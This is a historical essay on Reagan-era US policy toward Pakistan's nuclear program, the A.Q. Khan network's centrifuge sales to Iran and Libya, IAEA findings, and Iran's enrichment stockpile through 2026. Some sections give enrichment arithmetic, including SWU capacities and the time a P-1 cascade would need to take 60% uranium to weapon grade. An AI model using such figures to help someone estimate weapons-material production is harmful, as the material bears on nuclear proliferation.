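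Congress waived the Symington amendment for Pakistan only after Ronald Reagan became president. In 1981 it suspended the amendment for five years, which opened the way for a multi-billion-dollar aid package, but it required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. Secretary of State Alexander Haig was slightly less definite, writing to a senator that "in all probability" the United States would cut off aid after a test.

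The administration reasoned that a "broader bilateral relationship", with modern conventional arms, would make Pakistan feel secure enough to forgo the bomb, or at least to delay a test. The State Department's own intelligence bureau doubted this. It wrote in March 1981 that Pakistan "will not give up this program", and in June that Pakistan could probably already build a workable device and lacked only the fissile material. So even before the waiver passed, many officials hoped at most to prevent a test.

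The United States kept trying to slow Pakistan's nuclear program. Cables from 1981 and 1982 record protests to governments, including those of Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey, whose firms were selling, or about to sell, to Pakistani agents. The agents wanted inverters and, more alarmingly, metal hemispheres of the kind used in the core of a bomb.

### Walters and Zia

The order for hemispheres led Reagan to send Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, as an envoy to Zia in July 1982. Walters had to tell Zia that American intelligence had found that Pakistani representatives had given designs for bomb components to purchasing agents in several countries, who were to have the parts made for Pakistan. He explained that American law obliged the administration to inform Congress, and that a weapons program would destroy any chance of approval for the aid.

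Zia said that Pakistan had no weapons program and that nobody could have sent out such designs without his knowledge. He gave his word of honor as a soldier that Pakistan would not develop a weapon. Walters (1982) wrote in *My First Meeting with President Zia* that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. At dinner the next evening, Zia said of the American intelligence, "I accept its authenticity", but then handed over a letter to Reagan calling it a total fabrication.

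Walters took this as a way of saving face. In *My Final Meeting with President Zia* (1982) he reported that Zia now knew how closely the United States was watching, which would "certainly have an inhibiting effect". He also urged that officials who briefed Congress make every effort to keep the matter from becoming public. The prediction failed within months, as Pakistani agents went on buying. Walters returned in October to warn that aid was in "grave jeopardy", this time with drawings of Chinese-influenced weapon designs that American intelligence had obtained. Zia again denied everything, and asked for an advanced radar warning receiver for the F-16 fighters that Pakistan was about to get.

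The dispute over the receiver shows that some officials had come to see supplying Pakistan as a way to keep influence over it. CIA leaders warned that Pakistan would probably share the device with China. Secretary of State George Shultz favored supplying it, and a staff member of the National Intelligence Council argued that if the United States refused, it would lose its influence over Zia, which would deal a "serious blow" to nonproliferation. Pakistan got the receiver. On 26 November Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances", and warned that Pakistan might transfer nuclear technology to "unstable Arab countries". His paper listed options ranging from a warning to a cut-off of aid but did not recommend one.

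### The limits Reagan set

Reagan met Zia at the White House on 7 December 1982 and gave him four limits: no assembly or test of a nuclear device, no transfer of the technology for one, no breach of international safeguards, and no reprocessing outside safeguards. The list comes from a 1986 memorandum by Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Reagan added a 5% ceiling on enrichment in September 1984. The table lists assembly and testing separately because Pakistan treated them differently.

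| Limit | Means of checking | Did Pakistan keep it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly of a device | Intelligence; from 1985 the president also had to certify each year that Pakistan had no device | In doubt from 1985; by 1990 the president could no longer certify it | Aid continued until 1990, then stopped |
| No test | Intelligence; a full nuclear test is hard to hide | Until May 1998 | Further US sanctions in 1998 |
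| No transfer of the technology | Intelligence only | No, if Khan's sales count as Pakistan's | No known penalty in the 1980s |
| No breach of safeguards | IAEA inspection of the Karachi reactor | No diversion proved | Pressure to accept better monitoring |
| No unsafeguarded reprocessing | Intelligence, and IAEA accounting for the reactor's spent fuel | Apparently, through the 1980s | No penalty needed |
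| No enrichment above 5% | Intelligence; Pakistan refused inspection | No | Protests, while aid and arms sales continued |

Kahuta was built to enrich uranium to weapon grade, and Pakistan could do that without breaking any of the original limits, as long as it did not assemble the bomb. The two limits on safeguards and reprocessing mainly concerned plutonium, which was no longer Pakistan's quickest route to a bomb. The IAEA had complained in 1981 that it could not adequately monitor the Karachi reactor, and Walters's party spent much of the July meeting on that dispute. Walters noted in his cable that the Pakistanis seemed to welcome the distraction.

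The ban on testing held longest, but it restrained Pakistan less than it appeared to. By 1985, according to handwritten comments on a State Department paper, experts at the Department of Energy thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its design without a nuclear explosion. Its engineers could test the conventional explosives and the trigger separately.

The wording of the ban on transfers was ambiguous. Adelman's version covers technology for nuclear devices, which could be read to include bomb designs but not centrifuges. But Norman Wulf, an official at Adelman's agency, wrote in 1987 of a limit on "sensitive technology transfers". Khan later sold Libya both centrifuge technology and a bomb design, which violated the ban on either reading. Zia had told Walters in October 1982 that agents of an unnamed country had offered the Saudi king a bomb for $250 million, and that he had advised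 the king to decline. Both governments therefore knew that such a trade was possible, yet the published papers describe no arrangement for checking what left Pakistan.

### The 5% ceiling

The ceiling began in the summer of 1984, when Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, a level suitable for reactor fuel. Officials in Washington wanted the commitment in writing but disagreed about what to threaten. The Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact" on relations. Adelman wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because vaguer language might lead Zia to expect that aid would continue even if he began stockpiling weapons.

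In his letter of 12 September, Reagan wrote that enrichment above 5% would have "the same significance" as the acts he had already warned against, and the same implications for the security program. He did not say he would cut off aid. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes Zia's reply of 7 November, in which he denied any intention to make a bomb and promised not to embarrass the administration, but did not mention the 5% threshold. Some National Security Council staff wanted to press for limits they could verify. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

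Even if Pakistan had kept to the 5% limit, it would have done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. Pakistan exceeded the limit anyway. When Representative Stephen Solarz asked for independent verification in May 1986, officials in Islamabad called it an unacceptable intrusion on their sovereignty. The next month Adelman reported that Pakistan had gone above 5% and was enriching to levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and would conclude that he could do so "with impunity" unless Washington made him choose between aid and enrichment. The State Department took a milder approach. In its briefing papers for the Pakistani prime minister's visit in July, it suggested telling him only that continued aid would be hard to justify to Congress unless Pakistan showed some restraint. The prime minister publicly reaffirmed the 5% limit.

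In August 1987, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed this off and said the United States would "have to accept my word".

In practice, officials enforced a different promise, which Zia made at nearly every meeting, that he would not embarrass the United States. In a 1987 memorandum, an assistant secretary of state worried that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating" that pledge. According to the Wilson Center account, officials feared hearing the truth from Pakistan because they could then no longer tell Congress that Pakistan was not developing a bomb.

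### How enforcement gave way in the Pervez case

Congress tried to make the penalties harder to avoid. In June 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani trying to smuggle 50 krytrons out of the country. Krytrons are fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, a court convicted him of an export offense and the United States deported him. An official at the arms control agency later conceded that the State Department might have been reluctant to push the case "for fear of upsetting US-Pakistani relations".

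Congress passed two laws in 1985. The Solarz amendment required the president to end aid to any country whose government or agents illegally tried to export American goods that would contribute significantly to a nuclear explosive, unless he waived the penalty on security grounds. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Senator John Glenn had wanted the president to certify also that Pakistan was not developing a weapon. Perkovich (2006) writes in *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them* that the administration encouraged the Pressler version to deflect tougher sanctions. The narrower test mattered in July 1986, when State Department officials wrote that Kahuta at full capacity could produce enough material for several bombs a year but still judged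 that Pakistan did not possess a bomb.

The Solarz amendment was first tested in July 1987, when American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani businessman. His firm had sought maraging steel for Kahuta's centrifuges, as well as beryllium, a metal used in bomb triggers, and he had tried to bribe a customs official. His contact, Inam ul-Haq, a retired brigadier who ran a front company for Khan's laboratory, had slipped out of the United States just before the arrest.

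Journalists have alleged that the State Department tipped off the Pakistanis. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) quotes Armacost telling Zia that "we did alert" his government to an issue that needed urgent attention. In the same conversation, Armacost said the department had failed to get details of the customs investigation. He may have meant a general warning to stop buying illegally, so the quotation does not settle the question.

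Within days Wulf concluded that the facts met the Solarz amendment's conditions. State Department lawyers argued that the president could wait for the criminal trial. Solarz replied that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In notes for briefing Congress, the department said it was cautious because a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow on a Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan.

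That autumn the administration had an unusual chance to press Zia. The five-year waiver of the Symington amendment expired on 30 September 1987, which stopped new aid commitments without anyone having to impose a sanction. Adelman urged Reagan to delay the yearly certification until January and use the time to seek a halt to high enrichment. Shultz advised him to certify at once. On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, and the same day Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

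The government's own analysts did not believe Pervez had acted alone. On 29 December the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the purchasing network could not exist without official "approval, protection, and funding", and he linked the steel order directly to Khan's laboratory. On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it. The White House said Pakistan still honored "crucial nonproliferation criteria" and had promised to tighten its purchasing procedures. By then members of Khan's network had begun selling centrifuge technology to Iran. Congress renewed the Symington waiver, but for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested.

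One defense of these decisions is that the penalties were too blunt. Representative James Leach said at the time that the Solarz amendment put a president in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". The CIA warned in 1985 that if the United States cut off aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up the nuclear program. These risks were serious, but officials had milder options. Besides the delay that Adelman proposed, Wulf suggested withholding airborne radar aircraft until enrichment came down. Someone wrote "NO" beside his suggestion. The administration never tried a limited penalty, so nobody can say whether one would have worked.

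### The 1990 cut-off

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan once more that year but declined to in 1990. The Pressler amendment then ended American aid.

Many Pakistanis concluded that the United States had dropped them once it no longer needed them. Perkovich also treats the end of the Afghan war as the turning point. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, disputes that explanation in *The Blind Eye* (2018). According to a review in South Asian Voices, she argues that Pakistan's conduct in a 1990 crisis with India forced the decision. Pakistan prepared its nuclear weapons for a possible war and crossed privately agreed limits, particularly on enrichment and bomb cores, which left Bush no basis for certifying. The timing favors Akhtar, since Bush had certified Pakistan after the Soviet withdrawal. But the war's end also mattered, because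 previous presidents had received strong evidence and found reasons to continue the aid.

The aid cut-off came too late to prevent a bomb. Perkovich dates Pakistan's rudimentary weapon capability to 1987. He also argues that the cut-off reduced American contact with Pakistan and left Pakistani officials with little respect for rules that Washington had applied only when convenient. The United States also lost its main leverage, because it could not threaten to withhold aid it had already stopped.

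### A blind eye, or damage control?

Akhtar's title expresses the usual view, that Washington looked away from Pakistan's program because it wanted Pakistan's help. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, dispute this, arguing that the United States tried to keep Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building a bomb despite its strategic interests in each case. When that failed, they write, it negotiated deals to prevent tests, public declarations, the building of usable weapons, and transfers of nuclear material to other countries.

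Their account explains several things that indifference cannot. The Carter administration cut off aid to a country it wanted as a friend. American diplomats kept protesting to suppliers throughout the years of generous aid, and Reagan sent Walters to confront Zia at the height of the Afghan war. Pakistan did not test until 1998, after India had, although American pressure was probably only one reason for its restraint.

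The blind-eye account better explains the Pressler amendment's narrow test, the Solarz waiver, and what happened after Pakistan broke a promise. If limiting the program had been a firm aim, the discovery of enrichment above 90% should have led to some penalty for Pakistan. Reviewers of Rabinowitz and Miller raised a similar objection in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Hal Brands wondered whether Rabinowitz and Miller had overstated American opposition to Pakistan's program, and quoted Brown's remark about setting it aside. Julia Macdonald thought they had shown that Washington did more than people assume, but had not overturned the view that it was gentler with useful allies.

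The disagreement is partly about words. A reviewer of Rabinowitz's earlier book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, described the same kind of deal as turning a "blind eye" so long as the ally did not test. "Blind" is the wrong word, because officials saw the program fairly clearly. They had satellite photographs, the specifications of parts on order and an estimate of the enrichment level, but after 1979 they were willing to give up very little to stop the program.

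Rabinowitz and Miller's case is weakest on transfers from Pakistan to other countries. American officials had foreseen the danger of such transfers in 1979, and Reagan included a ban on them among his first limits. But the customs cases dealt with goods leaving the United States, the protests to suppliers with goods on their way to Pakistan, and the yearly certification with what Pakistan possessed. None of these measures required anyone to watch what Pakistan sent abroad.

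## What Iran bought and what it built from it

Iran was the first known buyer of Pakistan's centrifuge technology. It acquired drawings and sample parts of the P-1 in 1987, the year Armacost confronted Zia about enrichment above 90% at Kahuta. Most public knowledge of the purchases comes from the IAEA, which began asking about Iran's enrichment work in August 2002 and received several false accounts before a fuller one. Its reports separate Iran's statements from what inspectors could confirm. The distinction matters because Iran had reasons to understate both its purchases and its work.

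### The 1987 offer

Iranian officials say they turned to the black market in the mid-1980s after failing to get reactors and most kinds of nuclear fuel plant from foreign suppliers. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2007) describes a confidential letter about the purchase that the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran sent to the prime minister on 28 February 1987. The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March. Lewis (2005) cites a Washington Post report that three Iranian officials met two middlemen, the Sri Lankan Mohamed Farouq and the German Heinz Mebus, in Dubai that year.

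Iran showed the agency a single handwritten page setting out the offer and said no other record of it survived. *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006) forwarded the agency's description of the page to the Security Council. The page lists a dismantled sample centrifuge with drawings, plans for a "complete plant", materials for 2,000 machines, vacuum and electrical equipment, a workshop, and equipment for turning uranium gas into metal and casting it. Iran said it took only the drawings and some parts of one or two centrifuges from the offer, and that it bought several other items on the list directly from other suppliers.

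The drawings covered more than a single machine. In 2005 Iran let inspectors see a larger set of papers from the network, many dating from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan's engineers were struggling to get Kahuta working. The papers included manufacturing specifications, performance data and the cooling needs of a cascade. One drawing showed six cascades of 168 machines each, though Iran later built its own cascades with 164.

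One of the papers had no obvious civilian use. Its 15 pages described how to turn uranium hexafluoride into metal and cast the metal into hemispheres, the shape of the parts in a bomb core. Iran said the network had included the paper without being asked. The paper gave no dimensions for finished weapon parts, and the IAEA saw no sign that Iran had tried to cast the metal. In 2007 the IAEA sent a copy to Pakistan, which it called the "purported country of origin", and asked for more information.

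### The second purchase

Iran says it had no contact with the network for about six years after the first deal. In 1993, the network approached an Iranian company that bought computers for a government planning office, and the offer reached Iran's atomic energy organization. The network then supplied a second set of P-1 drawings and parts for 500 machines. The agency concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. The network was probably passing on a package it had put together for another customer, which may explain why Iran received drawings it already had, a question inspectors raised in 2005.

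| Period | Iran's account | What the IAEA established |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Drawings and parts of one or two dismantled P-1s | Consistent with interviews and purchasing records |
| 1987–1993 | Three researchers, and no contact with the network | Found nothing to contradict it |
| 1993 | The network made the new offer on its own initiative | Could not confirm it |
| 1994–1996 | Duplicate P-1 drawings and parts for 500 machines | Deliveries match the accounts of some network members |
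| 1996 | P-2 drawings, as compensation for poor P-1 parts | Key members of the network confirmed it |
| Until 2002 | No work on the P-2 | Experts had doubts in 2004; by 2007 the agency had no credible evidence of P-2 purchases in this period |

The reported dates of the shipments changed over time. A former Iranian official told inspectors of two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996. Shipping papers that Iran produced in 2005 pointed to four between 1994 and 1995. The first was in January 1994, nine months before the date Iran had given for its representatives' first meeting with the middlemen. Iran then said one representative had also made two trips in 1993, and his passport stamps appeared to support this. None of the papers detailed the contents of the crates, so the figure of 500 rests on what Iranians and network members said.

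Iran says its officials met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999, and that the later meetings were mostly about complaints and technical questions because many of the parts were poor. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for the P-2, Pakistan's better centrifuge, to make up for the bad P-1 parts. In 1997 it replaced a batch of faulty bellows, the flexible joints that let a long rotor bend slightly as it spins up.

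Parts for 500 centrifuges were enough for a pilot plant but too few to produce a bomb quickly. Even at 2 SWU a year each, 500 working machines would have needed about five years to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Iran gained more from having complete sets of parts to measure, assemble and copy.

### How inspectors proved the foreign link

Iran admitted in February 2003 that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz, but said it had developed the centrifuges by itself. Officials claimed the work had begun only in 1997 and relied on published literature, computer simulation and rotor tests without uranium. The IAEA's centrifuge experts inspected the equipment, questioned the Iranians and concluded that this was impossible, according to the agency's November 2004 summary of the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Their judgment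 is credible, since Kahuta had taken years to run properly even with Urenco's designs.

In August 2003 Iran changed its story, saying it had decided on a centrifuge program in 1985 and received P-1 drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. In October it also admitted to testing centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride gas in 1999 and 2002, at the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. The tests had used 1.9 kg of gas, imported in 1991, that Iran had earlier said was lost through leaking valves.

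Iran had tried to keep inspectors from learning what happened at Kalaye. It refused them access to the workshop in February 2003 and did not let them take samples in March. Before inspectors took samples in August, workers moved the equipment to another site and renovated one of the buildings, but the renovation did not remove all the uranium.

Inspectors collect samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles, which cling to equipment for years. Among about 300 samples from Iranian sites, laboratories found both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, although Iran said its centrifuges had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%. Either Iran had secretly enriched uranium to high levels, or the centrifuge parts had been contaminated before they arrived.

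The pattern of uranium particles suggested that the contamination came from abroad. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched particles, while imported parts carried highly enriched ones as well. Many particles with about 54% uranium-235 were on imported parts or on rotors that Iran had assembled from them. Inspectors also found some in the pilot plant at Natanz before it had started operating. Samples from the imported parts and from Kalaye contained uranium enriched up to about 70% and practically no depleted uranium, which enrichment on site would also have produced. Many particles contained extra uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so the enrichment plant had probably used recycled uranium. Some results from a possible country of origin also showed extra uranium-236, though at a different level.

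Inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to about 36%, mainly in one room at Kalaye and on machines used for balancing rotors. In its June 2004 report, the IAEA thought it unlikely that it could trace these particles to the country that had supplied most of the parts. By November, data from that country suggested that some of the highly enriched particles in Iran had come from elsewhere.

On 21 May 2005 the agency received centrifuge components from a member state it did not name. The sender was almost certainly Pakistan, because the agency had been negotiating for months to sample components in the country where most of Iran's imports originated. Its laboratory finished the tests in August, and the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from abroad.

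The tests left much of the low-enriched uranium and some of the highly enriched particles unexplained. Inspectors found no nuclear material in samples from the place outside Iran where the network had reportedly stored the parts before shipping them. The particles were strong evidence that the imported parts had been near another country's highly enriched uranium, but they could not by themselves identify the country. The case that it was Pakistan rests on the particles together with the P-1 drawings and the statements of Iranian officials and network members.

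### Twelve years from drawings to gas

Khan enriched uranium at Kahuta less than two and a half years after leaving the Netherlands. Iran took about 12 years to go from receiving its first P-1 drawings to feeding gas into a centrifuge. Both had designs and access to foreign suppliers, but Khan also had experience with Urenco's machines and a government willing to spend almost without limit.

Iran told the agency that it put little effort into the P-1 at first, with only three researchers working on it until 1993 and too few staff until 1997. Iran had a motive to understate its early interest in enrichment. But the agency found support for Iran's claim that it had trouble making reliable machines, both in its purchasing records and in the technical questions its staff asked the network. Iranian engineers had the drawings for years and still could not make all the parts well enough, as one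 would expect if much of the necessary skill was tacit.

Iran's centrifuge work sped up in the late 1990s. In 2001 Iran began building a pilot plant for about 1,000 machines and a main plant for more than 50,000 at Natanz. By 2002 it had fed uranium into as many as 19 centrifuges at the Kalaye workshop. It fed gas into the pilot plant's first centrifuge on 25 June 2003 and by October was finishing a cascade of 164 machines, which it shut down in November.

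Iran had to learn to make centrifuge components itself. It spread the work among domestic workshops, most of them belonging to military industries, and bought high-strength aluminium, maraging steel and vacuum equipment abroad. Its engineers also had to get the centrifuges to run reliably and join them into a cascade. The network had sold Iran cascade drawings, but the engineers still had to find and fix faults in individual machines themselves.

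Iran obtained the technology for converting uranium into gas from another source, China. When the contract for a conversion plant at Isfahan fell through in 1997, Iran kept the designs and built the plant with its own resources. The agency's experts found that Iran had largely followed those designs but had developed the processes for purifying uranium ore concentrate and making uranium metal in its own laboratories. Between March 2004 and November 2007, the plant produced uranium hexafluoride containing about 266 tonnes of uranium, far more than the centrifuges could use.

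By 3 November 2007 Iran had installed 18 cascades of 164 machines in the main plant at Natanz, a total of 2,952 centrifuges, and had fed gas into all of them. At their nominal output of 2 SWU a year each, they could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about a year. But twenty years after its first purchase Iran was still learning to run centrifuges, and these ran well below the rate that inspectors expected. Since February they had taken in about 1,240 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains roughly 840 kg of uranium, while a single bomb needs around 5,000 kg of natural uranium as feed.

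### From the P-1 to later machines

The centrifuges at Natanz in 2007 were IR-1s, Iran's version of the P-1. Iran also had the network's drawings for a successor, the P-2. Iran says nobody worked on them until 2002, when its atomic energy organization hired the owner of a private Tehran company to develop the machine.

The contractor changed the design at once because, he told inspectors, Iran could not make the P-2's maraging steel cylinders with their bellows. He made a shorter rotor from carbon composite instead. A long rotor has to pass through speeds at which it bends and shakes, and the bellows help it survive them. A shorter rotor can run below the first of those speeds without bellows, though it separates less uranium. He made seven rotors and tested them mechanically, without uranium.

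The agency's experts doubted that he could have done this within a year of first seeing the drawings, and suspected that someone had worked on the P-2 earlier. His search for parts also seemed too large for a small research project. He asked a European middleman about 4,000 magnets suitable for the P-2 and hinted at larger orders to come, which he said he did to get a better price. Inspectors later learned that he had obtained 150 and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers canceled. By 2007 the agency had accepted that Iran's account of the declared work on the P-2 matched its own findings, and it had no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or components before 2002.

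That November Iran told the agency that it had been testing a new generation of centrifuge. Iran's later models usually had carbon fiber rotors. Specialists generally regard the IR-2m and IR-4 as descendants of the P-2, with carbon fiber in place of the steel that Iran had found too difficult to work. The IR-6 is more distantly related, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the network's drawings. Iranian engineers did much of the development themselves, but they started from a design that Pakistan had already built and operated.

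### Iran's enrichment after two wars

The last reasonably firm figures for Iran's enriched uranium are for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives an estimated total of 9,874.9 kg. Of this, 440.9 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. Another 184.1 kg was enriched up to 20%, and most of the rest was at 5% or below.

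If the whole 440.9 kg was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven IAEA significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

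The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iranian officials have since said that the country no longer enriches uranium, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the uranium already enriched to 60% survived the strikes. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance, which could mean that Iran was moving the material or just working on the site.

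The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and within days satellite images showed new damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. The war further set back Iran's known plants, but it halted inspections again. In June the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. Its information on the centrifuges was even older, because since February 2021 inspectors had been shut out of the workshops that make and assemble them.

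The IAEA is particularly worried about a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that the agency still did not know exactly where in Isfahan the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The plant may be an empty hall, or the war may have destroyed it.

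Iran has told the agency that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and since the attacks of February 2026 they have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States had already told the board in September that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented access to the damaged sites.

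The basic design of the IR-1 therefore came entirely from Khan, and at least some of the later machines started from his designs. The conversion plant did not come from them, and Iran itself made and ran the centrifuges in large numbers. No one can divide the 60% stock neatly between Khan's designs and Iran's improvements, because the agency reports its figures by enrichment level, not by type of machine. But Iran's other attempt at enrichment, with lasers from several foreign suppliers, never got past experiments and a pilot plant that it dismantled in 2003. Unless Iran would have found another source of centrifuge technology, the network brought it materially closer to a bomb, and the strong claim that tolerated holdouts did no harm is false.

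Even the P-1, the oldest of these designs, could enrich uranium from 60% to 90%. Producing a significant quantity this way, with the leftover material at 20%, requires only about 62 SWU, compared with about 5,400 SWU when starting from natural uranium. At 1 SWU a year per machine, a single cascade of 164 P-1s could in principle do it in about four and a half months.

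## What Libya bought and why it produced no enriched uranium

Libya ordered twenty times as many centrifuges from the network as Iran did, and of a better type, yet it never enriched any uranium. The fullest account of its purchases is the IAEA's September 2008 report to its board, which followed more than four years of comparing Libya's statements with shipping papers, laboratory samples and interviews with members of the network. Libya cooperated with the inspectors, so the record is firmer than the one for Iran, but it has gaps. Crail, in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, points out that Libya first dated its dealings with Khan from 1995, about a decade too late, and corrected this only after network members had told the agency about earlier meetings. Libya could produce few documents on those years, and the agency called its statements about them "not inconsistent" with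 the evidence, a phrase it uses when nothing contradicts a state's account but there is too little information to confirm it.

### From drawings to an order for 10,000 machines

Libya was already trying to build centrifuges when Khan made his offer in January 1984. A European expert had begun helping Libyan technicians in the early 1980s. They experimented with two types of machine but had no working centrifuge when he left in 1992. The official who judged that Libya was not ready for Khan's offer seems to have been right.

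Khan met another senior official in late 1989 and again in January 1991, and this time Libya agreed to buy. It received some P-1 drawings and components that January but no complete machine, and the next month it appointed a committee of scientists to assess them. Libya has said the deal went no further because officials thought Khan's information was worth less than they had paid for it, and because the UN embargo of 1992 then blocked the remaining deliveries. The embargo probably mattered more, since much of the equipment Libya had ordered was left in storage in Dubai.

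In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its program and went back to the network. It wanted the P-2 centrifuge, which the IAEA calls the L-2 in Libya's case, but in 1997 the network sent the older P-1, or L-1. Libya received 20 assembled L-1s and components for another 200. According to the IAEA's May 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the components for the 200 did not include aluminium rotors or magnets. Some of the goods were second-hand, and at least one L-1 casing had been used until 1987 in the country that supplied it.

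Two L-2 centrifuges followed in September 2000. One lacked the final surface coating that protects the metal from corrosive uranium gas, so Libya could not have used it for enrichment, according to Albright and Hinderstein (2006) in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*. Libya ordered 5,000 L-2s and later raised the order to 10,000, along with feed and withdrawal stations, vacuum equipment, piping and drives. Albright and Hinderstein date the order to the late 1990s, but the IAEA, which later examined payment and shipping documents, places it after the two sample machines arrived. In late 2001 Libya acquired a machine shop, code-named Workshop 1001, through the network. It was to make spare and additional centrifuges once the first 10,000 had arrived.

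L-2 parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. The trade ended a year later, after authorities seized centrifuge parts on the ship BBC China and Libya renounced nuclear weapons. One container that the authorities had overlooked on the ship still reached Libya in March 2004.

As in Iran, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on some of the equipment, and Libya said the particles had come with it from abroad. Tests on the centrifuge components that the agency received in May 2005 supported this explanation. In its 2008 report, the agency named Pakistan as the sender of those components.

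### What the order could have produced

A P-2 could deliver about 5 SWU a year and a P-1 in Pakistan about 2, according to Albright and Shire (2008), in *Iran Installing More Advanced Centrifuges at Natanz Pilot Enrichment Plant*. The full order therefore had a nominal capacity of

10,000 × 5 = 50,000 SWU a year

At about 4,820 SWU for 25 kg of 90% HEU, that comes to

50,000 / 4,820 ≈ 10.4 lots of 25 kg a year

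or nearly 260 kg of HEU. Albright and Hinderstein, who use a round 200 SWU per kilogram, get 250 kg. The table applies the same calculation to the network's other sales. It assumes that every machine was complete and ran all year at its nominal rate, which none of them did.

| Machines | Capacity (SWU a year) | Time to produce 25 kg of 90% HEU |
|---|---|---|
| Libya's 20 assembled L-1s | 40 | About 120 years |
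| The same 20 and the 200 L-1s in parts | 440 | About 11 years |
| Iran's 500 P-1s in parts | 1,000 | About 5 years |
| Libya's first order of 5,000 L-2s | 25,000 | About 10 weeks |
| Libya's full order of 10,000 L-2s | 50,000 | About 5 weeks |

The L-2 order had fifty times the capacity of the machines Iran bought. Libya placed it before learning much from its L-1s, which could never have been more than practice machines.

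A plant of that size would also have needed about 84 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas a year, containing about 57 tonnes of uranium. Libya received about 2 tonnes of the gas through the network, in two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Once enriched, that would have provided roughly a quarter of the uranium for one bomb. Libya and the network had originally discussed 20 tonnes, enough to run the full plant for about three months.

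As of 2008 the agency had traced the route of the cylinders but could not confirm where the gas came from, because its impurities matched nothing in the historical databases. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan had said a Pakistani airliner carried enriched uranium to Libya in 2001, CBS News reported. The word "enriched" appears to be wrong, because the agency found natural uranium in the large cylinder and one small one, and depleted uranium in the other small one, according to its August 2004 update, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

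Libya had uranium but could not turn it into the gas that centrifuges enrich, so even with all 10,000 centrifuges assembled, it would have had almost no gas to feed them. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger, containing enough uranium to supply the full plant for about 28 years. In 1986 it bought a conversion plant in modules from a Japanese company, through a middleman outside Khan's network. The modules came without instructions for assembly or operation, and the section for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas Libya needed, never arrived. In 1995 Libyan scientists asked their government for equipment to fill that gap, without success. Albright and Hinderstein write that Khan's network had also promised Libya the means to make the gas, but inspectors found no sign that it had supplied them.

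### Why the centrifuges did not run

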